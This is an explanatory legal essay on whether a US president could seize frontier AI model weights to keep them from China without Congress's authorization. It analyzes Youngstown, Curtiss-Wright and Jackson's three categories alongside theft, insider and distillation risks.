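# Presidential foreign-affairs power and the seizure of AI model weights to keep them from China

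## The argument for seizing model weights to keep them from China

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The strongest American models come from a few developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and US officials want to keep China from getting those models. Their usual tool is export control, which requires a government license before goods, software or technology go abroad or to a foreign person. Congress authorized these controls by statute. A president in a hurry might want to go further and order the government to seize the weights without authorization from Congress.

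The obvious precedent, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), went against the president. The Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. But judges have often deferred more to presidents on foreign affairs than on domestic industry, so the case for seizing weights depends on persuading a court that the seizure is a matter of foreign affairs.

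### What a thief gets

A developer trains a model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its billions of weights until the output improves. Most of what the developer spends goes into producing those weights. The research organization RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone who copies the finished file avoids that cost. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word), and a thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

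Stolen model weights are harder to detect and recover than a stolen machine tool. The developer still has its own copy, so it may not know that anyone else has one. The thief can make more copies, and no court order is certain to reach them all. This has already happened on a small scale. RAND knew of at least one leading model, and possibly a second, that had leaked and could not be recovered. The cases were a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

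Model weights are easier to guard than the know-how behind them, because a frontier model's weights are a file of terabytes kept in known places. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this file with the know-how, which is spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories. A government can guard a server, but it can do little about an idea an engineer remembers. Weights are therefore the natural thing to seize, though seizing them would not stop the know-how from spreading.

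### Four routes to China, and one that leaves the weights at home

The first route is hacking. RAND's researchers identified 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, and Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* describes possible attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. Some of the methods are ordinary. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary of the RAND work by the law firm Hogan Lovells, includes using stolen credentials and exploiting software flaws that already have a fix.

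The second is an insider, an employee with access to the weights who could copy them for money, out of loyalty or under threat. Under US law, this can count as an export even if the copy never leaves the building. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

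The developer's own decisions could also let the weights reach China. It could sell or license them to a Chinese company, or to a middleman who passes them on. Or it could keep a copy in a foreign data center, say to serve customers nearby, where the host government or an intruder can get at the machines. An export ban can forbid both decisions, but hackers and spies would ignore it, so a president might think a ban isn't enough.

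Distillation differs from stealing a model's weights, though people often confuse the two. A rival sends the model a massive number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, without ever holding the weights. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (September 2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. Moonshot, for example, used answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. The companies gained access through ordinary subscriptions, cloud providers and a gray market of proxies that hid where the requests came from.

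*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The US agencies accept that the technique has legitimate uses, but they object to the scale of the alleged distillation and the evasion of the companies' terms of use.

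Distillation could undercut American limits on chip sales, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026). But it is a poor reason to seize weights. Moving them to a government vault would stop distillation only if the model also stopped answering the public, and the government could restrict public access without seizing the weights.

### Banning an export, cutting off access, seizing

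A president could do three rather different things to a developer here, and the law treats them differently.

Under an export ban, the developer still owns the weights, runs them and earns money from them, but may not send them abroad or release them to a foreign person without a license. The ban barely affects ordinary customers because, as Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the weights never leave the developer's servers when people use a model over the internet. It would instead affect the developer's own foreign employees.

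An access order limits whom a developer may serve with its running model. The Commerce Department issued one in June 2026, ordering Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, but it kept the weights.

Seizure means the government takes possession or control of property. Taking one copy of a model's weights would not keep them from China, because the other copies would remain. The government would have to control every copy, including those on research machines and those on rented servers used to serve customers. It might do this by temporarily taking over the servers or by taking over the company. People tend to call all of this "nationalization," but The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word can obscure as much as it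 clarifies.

Seizure also requires compensation, which the other two usually don't. Justice William Douglas, concurring in the steel case, wrote that even a takeover of a week or a month is a taking of property, and the Fifth Amendment obliges the government to pay for it.

### Power without a statute

Inherent power is power that a president claims directly from the Constitution, without relying on an act of Congress. In his *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* concurrence (a separate opinion that agreed with the result), Justice Robert Jackson complained that people used "inherent," "implied," "war" and "emergency" powers interchangeably and without fixed meanings. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Scope of the President's Article II Foreign Policy Authorities* (2025) draws a more useful distinction between claims of *independent* power, which lets a president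 act as long as Congress hasn't forbidden it, and claims of *exclusive* power, which Congress can't restrict. A claim of exclusive power is much broader, and a president who seized weights might need to make it, depending on what Congress has already enacted.

In an opinion quoted by Lawfare, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel says presidents most commonly use inherent power in "the foreign affairs area," with "pockets" at home. That office works for the president, so its view is worth knowing but doesn't settle much.

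The text of the Constitution gives the president a fairly short list of foreign-affairs powers. Article II vests "the executive Power" in the president, who also commands the army and navy, receives foreign ambassadors and carries out the laws. The president can also make treaties and appoint ambassadors, but only with the Senate's consent, as the National Constitution Center notes.

Article I gives Congress a longer list of powers. The Council on Foreign Relations names the powers to regulate commerce with foreign nations, declare war, raise armies, maintain a navy and make rules for the armed forces. Congress also controls taxes and spending. The power over commerce with foreign nations, known as the Foreign Commerce Clause, matters a lot here because selling weights to a Chinese buyer is plainly foreign commerce. The University of Texas' *Constitutional Powers in Foreign Policy* also lists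 a more obscure power that might matter, the power to "make Rules concerning Captures on Land and Water." The framers had enemy ships and cargoes in mind, but the clause gives Congress a power over taking property.

Neither list contains a general power over foreign affairs. The Heritage Foundation's *A Note on the Foreign Affairs Power* gives the sources from which courts and commentators have tried to derive one: the specific powers added together, the structure of the federal system, or the sovereignty that every nation has under international law. Even if one of these derivations works, it establishes only that the federal government has the power, not which branch holds it. Some scholars read "the executive Power" as including any foreign-affairs authority the text doesn't give to someone else. Others think the framers never saw foreign affairs as a separate kind of power, in which case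 a president needs the same sort of authority to act abroad as at home.

### Jackson's three categories

With so little text to go on, courts mostly use a test from Jackson's 1952 opinion. Jackson reasoned that a president's power rises and falls with what Congress has done. The president could therefore have more or less power to issue the same order, such as one requiring a developer to hand its weights over to the Commerce Department, depending on the law Congress had passed beforehand.

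1. **Congress has authorized the act.** Suppose a statute lets the president take custody of weights that a foreign state is about to steal, and the president uses it. Presidential power is then at its maximum, because it includes everything the president has plus everything Congress can hand over. A challenger would carry a heavy burden.
2. **Congress is silent.** Suppose no statute deals with the subject either way. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight," in which both branches may have authority or nobody is sure who does. Jackson expected the result to turn on "the imperatives of events" more than on abstract legal theory.
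3. **Congress is against it.** Suppose a statute allows officials to take weights only after a judge approves, and the president skips the judge. Power is now "at its lowest ebb." The president wins only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's reach altogether.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has since described the categories as a spectrum running from authorization to prohibition. The Court has also been vague about how closely judges should examine cases in the middle. Congress's silence can help a president there, because courts sometimes treat long toleration of a practice as consent, which lawyers call acquiescence. In the third category, the Court appears to have sided with a president against a foreign-policy statute only once, in 2015. A president who wants to seize weights would therefore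 much rather argue from the second category.

### Four claimed differences from the steel mills

The argument is strongest in an emergency. Suppose intelligence agencies find Chinese operatives inside a developer's network, hours from copying its newest model, and the company can't get them out. The president orders federal officers to take control of the servers that hold the weights and disconnect them. Justice Tom Clark voted against Truman, but he still believed that where Congress has set no procedure for a crisis, the president's power to act "depends upon the gravity of the situation." This situation would be very grave, because the loss would be permanent and Congress could not vote in time to prevent it.

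The president's lawyers would then have to explain why Truman's defeat doesn't decide the matter. They could point to four differences, and the cases discussed below test each one.

The lawyers would first argue that seizing the weights would be aimed at a foreign state, whereas Truman stepped into a wage dispute between American companies and an American union. Jackson allowed the president the "widest latitude" in commanding national force "when turned against the outside world," but not when a president turned it inward on a labor dispute. Jackson was writing about the armed forces, and the lawyers would extend his reasoning to stopping foreign spies.

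The argument also depends on what is being seized. A steel mill in Ohio stays there whatever happens to its owners, but a model's weights can be sent from a server in California to one in China within a day, without passing through customs. The lawyers would compare the order to stopping forbidden cargo at a dock. Because a file passes through no such checkpoint, they would argue, the government has to act before it is sent.

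The purpose also differs. Truman needed steel, so the mills had to keep running under government authority. A president worried about China doesn't need the model to produce anything, and could keep the weights on a disconnected machine where nobody could copy them. On this view, the seizure looks more like an embargo than the management of an industry.

Finally, the seizure could be narrow and temporary. Truman's order covered most of the steel industry, but an order about weights could name one model at one developer and expire once the intruders were gone and the security holes were closed. The developer would keep its staff, offices and other models, and it would get the weights back afterward, since the government would not want them for itself.

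## Youngstown (1952), the steel seizure case

By the spring of 1952, American troops had been fighting in Korea for almost two years, and since late 1950 they had been fighting China as well as North Korea. Congress had never declared war, but it had paid for a huge military buildup and had let the government control wages and prices to keep the spending from causing runaway inflation.

The steel dispute grew out of those controls. The steelworkers' contract expired at the end of 1951, and their union wanted higher pay. The companies wanted steep price increases in return, and ABA Journal's *April 8, 1952* recounts that labor talks stalled when the federal price office pared back the increases they sought. Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, which could recommend a settlement but not impose one. In March the board proposed a raise averaging 13¼ cents an hour, which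 Truman defended as fair in a broadcast (Truman Library, 1952). The union accepted, the companies refused, and the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9.

About two hours before the strike deadline, Truman signed Executive Order 10340, which directed Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer made each company's president its operating manager for the government, the managers carried on as before, and the companies could still pay dividends. The union called off the strike.

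Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning. In a second message on April 21, he wrote that Congress could reject it. Congress passed no law approving or rejecting the seizure, although the Senate attached language to three spending bills to deny money for any seizure that no statute authorized.

The companies had gone to court the same night. According to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, Assistant Attorney General Holmes Baldridge told the district court that the seizure rested on the president's inherent executive power and not on any statute. Judge Pine ruled against the government on April 29, the steelworkers walked out at once, and an appeals court put the ruling on hold. The Supreme Court heard the case in mid-May and ruled against Truman 6–3 on June 2.

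Justice Hugo Black wrote the opinion of the Court, and Annenberg Classroom lists separate opinions by each of the other five justices in the majority. All six agreed that Truman had exceeded his powers, but for different reasons, and a president who wanted to seize model weights would look to those differences for a legal argument.

### Truman was worried about China too

The first argument for seizing weights, that the president would be dealing with a foreign state while Truman was dealing with a wage dispute, understates Truman's case. In his broadcast on the steel seizure, Truman said he had to think about soldiers in Korea "facing the Chinese Communists," about allies in Europe, and about the atomic energy program.

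Truman Library's *Executive Order 10340* makes the same case in more formal language. Before mentioning the dispute over pay, it cites the fighting in Korea, the American forces stationed overseas to help defend the Atlantic allies, the weapons those allies needed from American factories, and the work of the Atomic Energy Commission.

The government's *Brief for Petitioner* devoted several pages to what it called "the military and foreign affairs crisis," covering the Soviet takeover of eastern Europe, the North Atlantic Treaty, the first Soviet atomic explosion and China's entry into the Korean War. It listed a role as "sole organ of the Nation in its external relations" among the sources of Truman's power, though Article II does not contain that phrase. It also cited *Curtiss-Wright* (1936), an arms embargo case that Jackson dealt with in a footnote.

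The lawyers supported this with sworn statements from officials. Defense Secretary Lovett swore that 35 percent of the country's output of one form of steel was going into ammunition, and that 80 percent of that ammunition was going to Korea. He said American forces were holding the line with ammunition rather than soldiers' lives. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission swore that missed deliveries would delay the plants meant to make more atomic weapons. The steel companies filed nothing to contradict these statements.

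The foreign-affairs case had limits. According to the brief, direct shipments to the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission made up roughly 15 percent of all iron and steel shipments in February 1952. Secretary Sawyer's affidavit includes an estimate of how many miles of highway construction would be lost in a shutdown. Truman spent most of the broadcast attacking the companies over prices, including a proposed increase of $12 a ton that he called "about the most outrageous thing I ever heard of." "Domestic production" is a fair description of what Truman seized and of the dispute that led to the seizure, but it leaves out much of his reason for acting.

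A foreign purpose alone can't be enough to distinguish a seizure of weights, because Truman had one, backed by sworn evidence, and he lost. The president's lawyers would need to argue more narrowly that the foreign state is more directly involved. In 1952 China's connection to the steel mills was indirect. Chinese troops were fighting Americans, who needed shells made with steel, and an American strike was about to stop steel production. Chinese hackers inside a developer's network, by contrast, are trying to take the same weights the president wants to seize. Whether this difference has any legal effect depends on why each justice voted against Truman.

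### Black's opinion

Black reasoned that a president's power to issue an order has to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Two statutes let the president take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted it hadn't met them. It had called the procedure in one of the statutes, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis.

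The only remaining possible source of authority was the Constitution. The government relied on the president's command of the armed forces and cited cases that gave broad powers to commanders in a "theater of war," meaning an area of active fighting. Black was willing to accept that the theater of war was "an expanding concept," but he would not stretch it to cover the takeover of private mills because of a strike. He wrote that this was a job "for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities."

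The president's duty to carry out the laws didn't justify the seizure either. Black pointed out that Truman's order read like a statute. It gave reasons for a policy, announced the policy, and authorized an official to make further rules. Truman was therefore making law when his job was to execute it. Black added that even if earlier presidents had seized businesses without Congress's permission, Congress had not lost its lawmaking power as a result.

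Black's main objection was that Truman's order made policy, which is Congress's job. An order that sets a policy on who may hold a frontier model and directs the Commerce Department to take possession looks as much like legislation as Truman's did. A president seizing weights could still try to distinguish the case. Black's sentence about military power concerns labor disputes, and his opinion never discusses the claim that the president is the nation's sole organ in foreign affairs. The theater-of-war argument might also be more persuasive when the enemy is operating inside an American data center.

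### What Congress refused in 1947

Truman's lawyers argued that no statute purported to take away the power he had used. The text of the main labor statute, the Labor Management Relations Act of 1947 (usually called Taft-Hartley), supported them. It does not authorize seizure, but it doesn't expressly forbid it. Under the act's procedure for strikes that endanger the nation, the president appoints a board of inquiry, may then ask a court to stop the strike for up to 80 days, and reports to Congress if the dispute continues.

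Justice Felix Frankfurter thought Congress's refusal to give the president a general seizure power was as decisive as an express ban. In his paraphrase, Congress had told the president, "You may not seize." He recounted that telephone and coal strikes had alarmed Congress in the winter of 1946, and that the president's wartime power to seize plants ran out at the end of that year. One proposed amendment would have let the president seize any industry facing a production cut if seizure was necessary to protect public health and security. The House voted it down by more than three to one. The Senate's labor committee also considered and rejected a general seizure power, preferring to pass a special law if a particular emergency called for one.

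Truman had practical reasons for not using Taft-Hartley. He said in the broadcast that the board of inquiry would need a week or two to report, with the mills shut in the meantime, and that the union had already put off its strike for 99 days, longer than a court could have ordered. These are decent reasons for finding the statute inconvenient, but they don't show that Congress had left the choice to him.

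Jackson put the case in the third category, where the president acts against the will of Congress, because Congress had already provided three courses of action. The government could seize a plant that failed to fill a compulsory order, condemn property by the ordinary legal process, or use the 1947 procedure when a strike threatened the wider economy. Truman had used none of these to take the mills. Congress had therefore not left seizure of property "an open field," and Truman could not claim the flexible treatment that Jackson allowed when Congress is silent.

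In 1947 Congress considered giving the president the exact power Truman wanted, and declined. That refusal settles how to read the third of those laws. Without it, Truman could have argued that Congress was silent on seizure because it never thought about it when it wrote the strike procedure. In a case like this, Jackson's test leaves the president only his own powers minus whatever Congress may control. Congress can plainly make laws about strikes and about taking property, so Truman had no power left to seize the mills.

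For model weights, then, the bills Congress has rejected could matter as well as the statutes it has passed. Frankfurter also found that Congress had authorized seizures of factories, transport or communications at least 16 times since 1916, each time with limits on when, how or for how long. A judge could infer that Congress sees seizure as a power for it to grant, and only in limited form.

### Where the other opinions leave room

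Justice William Douglas left the President almost no room to seize property without Congress. He reasoned that because a seizure requires compensation and only Congress can raise the money, only Congress can authorize a seizure or make it lawful afterward. Seizing a frontier developer's newest model could cost the Treasury billions of dollars, and it's hard to see how a foreign threat would overcome Douglas's objection.

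Frankfurter was more cautious and expressly declined to say what would happen if a seizure were for "a short, explicitly temporary period" and ended automatically unless Congress approved it. A president's lawyers would probably draft an order seizing model weights to fit that description. Truman's order was temporary too, but it had no end date. Sawyer was to return the mills when he judged that the government no longer needed them. An order that lapsed after ten days unless Congress approved it would differ from Truman's on the point Frankfurter left open, but he gave no hint of how he would have decided it.

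Frankfurter also thought that a long presidential practice, known to Congress and never questioned, could become part of what "executive Power" means. His model was *Midwest Oil*, a 1915 case about public land, which presidents had withdrawn from private claims 252 times over 80 years. He found only three comparable peacetime seizures of industry, all between June and December 1941. A president seizing AI models could not point to any practice like the land withdrawals.

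Justice Harold Burton's opinion offers better support for seizing model weights. He wrote that the steel strike was not comparable to "an imminent invasion or threatened attack," and that the Court was not deciding what a president could do in such a catastrophe. An intrusion by a foreign intelligence service is at least closer to an attack than a labor strike is. Justice Tom Clark's allowance for grave emergencies supports the argument in the same way. But both justices voted against the steel seizure, relying on the procedures Congress had provided.

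Chief Justice Fred Vinson, joined by Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton, would have upheld the seizure. Vinson thought the majority had left the president powerless when only the president could act. His dissent begins with the world situation, citing more than 108,000 American casualties in Korea and the $130 billion that Congress had appropriated for defense and aid to allies since the war began. Vinson reasoned that Congress had ordered these programs and they needed steel, so by keeping the mills open Truman was preserving Congress's own policy until Congress could decide what to do.

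The dissenters also relied on Abraham Lincoln, who seized the rail and telegraph lines leading to Washington during the Civil War without a statute, a power Congress later confirmed. Frankfurter replied that Lincoln had acted where fighting had already cut off troops on their way to the capital, a very different situation from the one in Pennsylvania in 1952.

Vinson's dissent is an imperfect fit for a seizure of model weights. His argument depends on the seizure helping to carry out existing laws. The president could cite the export control laws, but would then have to explain why their procedures weren't enough. Vinson also stressed that the country's entire basic steel production was about to stop. He dismissed worries about presidents seizing a farm, a grocery store or "even a single industrial plant," because nobody had asked the Court to approve that. A narrow order covering one model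 at one company might appeal to Frankfurter, but it would lack some of the scale that made the emergency so serious to Vinson.

### Force turned outward and force turned inward

Jackson's concurrence has two passages on foreign affairs, which support different conclusions. In the first, Jackson gives the president latitude to use force against the outside world, and the president's lawyers would quote this. But he denies that latitude when force is used at home "because of a lawful economic struggle between industry and labor."

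In the second passage, Jackson answers an argument about Korea. Truman had sent troops there on his own authority, and the government claimed that this gave him "affirmative power" to seize whatever was needed to supply them. Jackson wrote that presidents already conduct foreign affairs with few controls and often in secret. He could think of no doctrine "more sinister and alarming" than one that let a president also gain "mastery over the internal affairs of the country" by committing troops to "some foreign venture." The limits on a president's power at home would then depend on his own decisions abroad.

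Suppose federal officers take control of a developer's servers in California because Chinese hackers are about to copy a model. It is unclear whether that force is turned outward, against the hackers, or inward, against the developer.

The argument that the seizure would turn presidential power "outward" begins with a gap in Jackson's wording. He contrasted the outside world with a lawful labor dispute, and a foreign spy inside an American network is neither. His warning about foreign ventures doesn't quite fit either, because China acted first and the president hasn't sent anyone abroad. The president's lawyers could add that Jackson was rejecting seizures justified by military need, whereas here the government would be keeping the weights from an enemy and might have no use for them itself.

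The argument that the seizure is directed "inward" starts with whose property it is. The servers are in California, an American company runs its business on them, and the company committed no crime by being hacked. Officers acting against the hackers would also be taking control away from the company. Jackson wrote that command of the army and navy did not put the president in command of "the country, its industries and its inhabitants." He pointed to the Third Amendment, under which the military may house soldiers in a private home in wartime only as a law prescribes. It's hard to see why the president would need a statute to do that but not to take control of a data center.

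Jackson's warning also applies to more than sending troops. He feared that presidents would enlarge their power at home through foreign-affairs decisions that nobody else could check. Evidence of a Chinese intrusion would probably be secret, and the president would judge how serious the intrusion was.

On the most natural reading of Jackson's wording, driving the hackers out of the network or disabling their machines abroad is force turned outward, while taking the servers from the developer is force turned inward, even though the reason for taking them is foreign. The wording leaves some room to argue otherwise, but it doesn't give the president the latitude Jackson reserved for force used against the outside world.

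### The argument that AI is not like steel

In 2023, The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* argued that a president could take partial control of AI companies without waiting for Congress. It argued that the profit motive keeps companies from voluntarily pausing dangerous work, so the government has to decide whether anyone builds a "god-like" system.

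The proposal is milder than a seizure. The president would appoint nonvoting directors to the boards of companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind. They could read every internal document about AI development, would have some say over whether projects were compatible with national security, and would report to the president, who would pass the reports to Congress. The order would expire after a year unless renewed. Congress could override it sooner. Until then, the order would rest on what the article considers "an inherent emergency power of the president," as taking the Manhattan Project out of private hands would have.

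The article gives two reasons why *Youngstown* doesn't bar the order. First, the steel companies were only making steel, whereas AI companies may be creating a threat to the state's existence. Second, the government would be gathering intelligence and leaving ownership in private hands, so the order would not be a taking that requires compensation.

The second reason does not help a president who wants the weights, because the article says its plan avoids taking possession of them. The first could be adapted by treating theft by China as the threat, although the article expresses little concern about China and predicts that the Chinese government will keep AI under control.

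Jackson's opinion is a fairly direct answer to that first reason. His categories depend on what Congress has done about a subject, and a more dangerous product doesn't change that. He also rejected an unwritten emergency power. He wrote that the framers knew about emergencies but gave no express extra authority for them, apart from the power to suspend habeas corpus (the right to challenge a detention in court) during rebellion or invasion. Jackson suspected they had seen that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies." He preferred that Congress pass emergency powers in advance, for a president to use when a crisis came.

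## Curtiss-Wright (1936), the arms embargo case

Truman's lawyers could cite one Supreme Court case, Curtiss-Wright, in which a president had kept weapons from particular foreign states and the government had won. The case arose from the Chaco War, which Bolivia and Paraguay had been fighting since 1932 over the lowlands between them. By 1934 Congress hoped that cutting off American arms might help end the war.

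On May 28, 1934, Congress passed a joint resolution, which has the force of law once the president signs it. The resolution made it a crime to sell arms "in any place in the United States" to Bolivia or Paraguay, or to anyone acting for them. The ban would take effect only if the president consulted other governments in the Americas, found that it might help restore peace, and proclaimed it. He could also make exceptions. Anyone who broke the ban faced a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. President Franklin Roosevelt proclaimed the ban the same day and lifted it in November 1935.

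Two months later, federal prosecutors obtained an indictment against the Curtiss-Wright Export Corporation and several others. According to Justice George Sutherland's opinion for the Supreme Court in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp* (1936), it charged the defendants with conspiring, beginning the day after Roosevelt's proclamation, to sell fifteen machine guns to Bolivia.

The defendants argued that even if this was true, it was no crime, because the resolution was invalid. Congress had let the president decide whether the ban should start, when it should end and whom to exempt. They said this gave Congress's lawmaking power to the president. The Supreme Court had accepted similar arguments in 1935, when it struck down two parts of Roosevelt's New Deal for giving him too much of that power. The trial judge agreed with the defendants, and the government appealed directly to the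 Supreme Court.

### What the Court decided

The Court ruled for the government 7–1 on December 21, 1936. Sutherland, who wrote the opinion, assumed without deciding that such a loose grant of power would be invalid for a domestic matter. He then asked whether this grant could stand because its only aim was to remedy "a hurtful condition within foreign territory."

Justice Sutherland thought Congress could let the president decide when to impose the embargo, partly for practical reasons. Whether an embargo will help may depend on talks with other governments and on confidential reports from diplomats and agents. The president has access to both, and Congress usually doesn't.

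Sutherland also relied on history. An act of 1794 let the president lay an embargo on all ships in American ports whenever public safety required it. An act of 1795 let him permit arms exports that the law otherwise banned. Sutherland reviewed a long series of such laws and concluded that a practice followed by nearly every Congress for a century and a half deserved unusual weight.

The Court held that Congress may give a president broad discretion over an arms embargo. That holding does not settle what a president may do without authorization from Congress.

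The defendants also argued that Roosevelt wiped out any earlier offenses when he lifted the ban. In a less famous part of the opinion, Sutherland replied that only Congress, not the president, could repeal the resolution. It had been law from the start, though "dormant" until the president made his finding.

### Sutherland's two larger claims

Lawyers mostly remember the case for several pages of dicta, which are statements that the decision didn't need and that don't bind later courts.

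In the first of these passages, Sutherland set out a theory of where power over foreign affairs comes from. At home, he wrote, the federal government has only the powers that the Constitution takes from the states and gives to it. But the states never had power over war, peace and treaties, so they could not have given it up. That power had belonged to the British Crown, and at independence it passed directly to the colonies as a single body, the United States. The federal government would therefore have this power even if the Constitution had never mentioned it.

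The second passage is about who uses that power. Sutherland wrote that the president alone speaks and listens for the nation, and quoted John Marshall, the future chief justice, who in 1800 had called the president "the sole organ of the nation in its external relations." He then said that Roosevelt had acted with both the authority Congress gave him and the "plenary [complete] and exclusive power" of the sole organ, which did not require an act of Congress.

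These claims are separate, and a president who wants to seize model weights needs the second. The inherited-sovereignty theory gives power to the nation, not to any one branch, and there was no president in 1776 to receive it. According to the Heritage Foundation, the scholar Louis Henkin accepted a foreign-affairs power based on sovereignty and nationhood, but one exercised by Congress. Henkin's version would support Congress in passing a law about weights but would do little for a president who acted without one.

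Sutherland also wrote that the sole-organ power, like every other governmental power, must be exercised "in subordination to the applicable provisions ..." He didn't say which provisions he meant. The Fifth Amendment's requirement that the government pay for property it takes and the clause that gives Congress power over foreign commerce are obvious candidates.

### Why it looks like the nearest precedent

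On its facts, the embargo resembles an order about model weights much more than the steel seizure does. The steel was meant for American forces and factories, while the machine guns were goods of military value that the government wanted to keep from two named states. The resolution also covered middlemen, through whom weights might reach China. The government has briefly treated weights as a strategic good too. Lawfare notes that a Biden administration rule put them on the export control list, and that President Trump later rescinded the rule.

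The case also helps the argument for a seizure inside the United States. The indictment concerned a domestic sale, yet Sutherland treated the resolution as dealing with a situation "entirely external" to the country because he looked at the ban's purpose. A president's lawyers could make the same argument about seizing a server in California, since the purpose would be to keep the model weights from China.

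The opinion's practical reasoning would also help them. The president would see secret evidence of a Chinese intrusion before Congress did, and Sutherland cited this kind of advantage as a reason to allow a president wide discretion.

The location of the harm weakens the comparison. The "hurtful condition" in 1934 was a war in South America, while in a hacking case the intrusion is in an American company's network and the government is protecting something at home from a foreign state. A court could still call that foreign affairs, but it would have to stretch Sutherland's description.

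### Authorization and remedy

One larger difference between the embargo and a weights seizure is that Congress had authorized the embargo. Roosevelt's proclamation said that he was acting "under and by virtue of the authority conferred in me" by the resolution, and claimed no other power. This puts the case in Jackson's first category, where the president has Congress's backing. A president who seized weights without a statute would be at best in the second, where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.

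The embargo also differs from a seizure in its remedy. The resolution barred companies from selling to two customers and punished those that did, but it gave the government no power to take the machine guns or the factory that made them. Curtiss-Wright could go on making weapons and selling them to everyone else, and it could contest the charge in court before paying any fine. If the government seized a developer's servers, the developer would lose the use of them before it could contest the seizure.

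This matters most when the danger is theft, because a developer that has been hacked has made no sale to prosecute. That may be a good practical reason for going further than Roosevelt did, but it also means that the precedent doesn't cover the action the president would need to take.

In a 1919 book, Sutherland wrote that a citizen's "property, liberty, life" might all be required in wartime. He did not repeat this in his *Curtiss-Wright* opinion, which concerned a country at peace and did not address the seizure of property.

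### Jackson's Christmas present

Robert Jackson had been on both sides of this argument. In 1940, as attorney general, he advised Roosevelt on a plan to trade Britain fifty old destroyers for leases on naval and air bases. According to Louis Fisher, in *Sources and Limits for Presidential Power*, Jackson's opinion quoted the sole-organ passage as an authoritative definition of the president's power, but added that the power was "not unlimited." Jackson also cited a statute that allowed the transfer if the Navy's top officer certified that the ships weren't essential to American defense. Fisher thinks the opinion could have relied on that statute alone.

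A year later, in a book, Jackson called *Curtiss-Wright* "a Christmas present to the President." The Court had issued the decision just before Christmas, and it gave the president a larger power than the government had asked for.

By 1952 Jackson was on the Court, and Truman's lawyers were relying on the same passage. He replied in a footnote to his concurrence in *Youngstown Co. v. Sawyer*. The footnote accompanies his first category, cases in which the president acts with Congress's authorization, and Jackson wrote that the broadest recent statements of presidential power came from such cases. The question in *Curtiss-Wright*, he wrote, was whether a president could act "under and in accord with an Act of Congress," not whether he could act without Congress. Jackson called much of the opinion dictum and located its actual reasoning in the passage on why Congress need not set narrow standards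 in foreign affairs.

Jackson wrote in the footnote that Sutherland had "intimated" that a president might act in external affairs without authority from Congress, but had not suggested that a president might act contrary to a statute. If Congress has said nothing about taking weights, the president can cite *Curtiss-Wright* as a hint of independent power, though a hint is weak support for taking a company's most valuable property. If Congress has laid down a different procedure, the hint doesn't help the president, because Jackson didn't read the case as reaching that far.

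### What Marshall meant in 1800

The sole-organ passage rests on a quotation that historians have criticized for decades. Fisher, the most persistent critic, worked on the separation of powers for the Congressional Research Service and the Library of Congress for forty years, and in 2014 he filed a brief asking the Supreme Court to correct the mistake. He is therefore an advocate as well as a historian, but the speech supports him on the main point.

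The speech concerned a sailor accused of murder on a British warship, the *Hermione*. He called himself Jonathan Robbins and claimed to be an American from Danbury, Connecticut, although people in Danbury certified that no family named Robbins had lived there. American officials concluded he was an Irishman named Thomas Nash, and President John Adams had him handed over to Britain. Adams's opponents in the House, who supported Thomas Jefferson in that year's election, said the president had interfered with a case before an American court, and some wanted to impeach or censure him.

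Marshall, then a congressman, defended Adams by arguing that he was carrying out a law, as Fisher recounts in *The Staying Power of Erroneous Dicta* (2016). The Jay Treaty with Britain required each country to hand over people charged with murder. The Constitution makes treaties law, and the president carries out the laws. Britain had asked the president for the man because foreign governments deal with the United States through the president. Adams had followed a policy that a president and the Senate had already made together, not one of his own.

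The historian Charles Lofgren came to the same conclusion in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1973. He thought Marshall evidently did not believe that being the only one to communicate with other nations made the president the sole maker of foreign policy. On this reading, "organ" means something like a mouthpiece. Only the president can officially tell China that the United States objects to the theft of weights, but that doesn't give the president power over the company that owns them.

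The word "organ" was also less exclusive than it sounds. *The Organs of U.S. Foreign Affairs*, a study of nineteenth-century practice, found that people at the time also called cabinet secretaries, Congress and the courts "organs" in foreign relations.

### The trouble with inherited sovereignty

Sutherland's other theory has fared no better with scholars, though he had some evidence for it. The Continental Congress ran the war against Britain before the Constitution existed, and the peace treaty of 1783 was made with the "United States of America." He also quoted Rufus King, a delegate to the Constitutional Convention, who said that the states could make neither war, nor peace, nor treaties.

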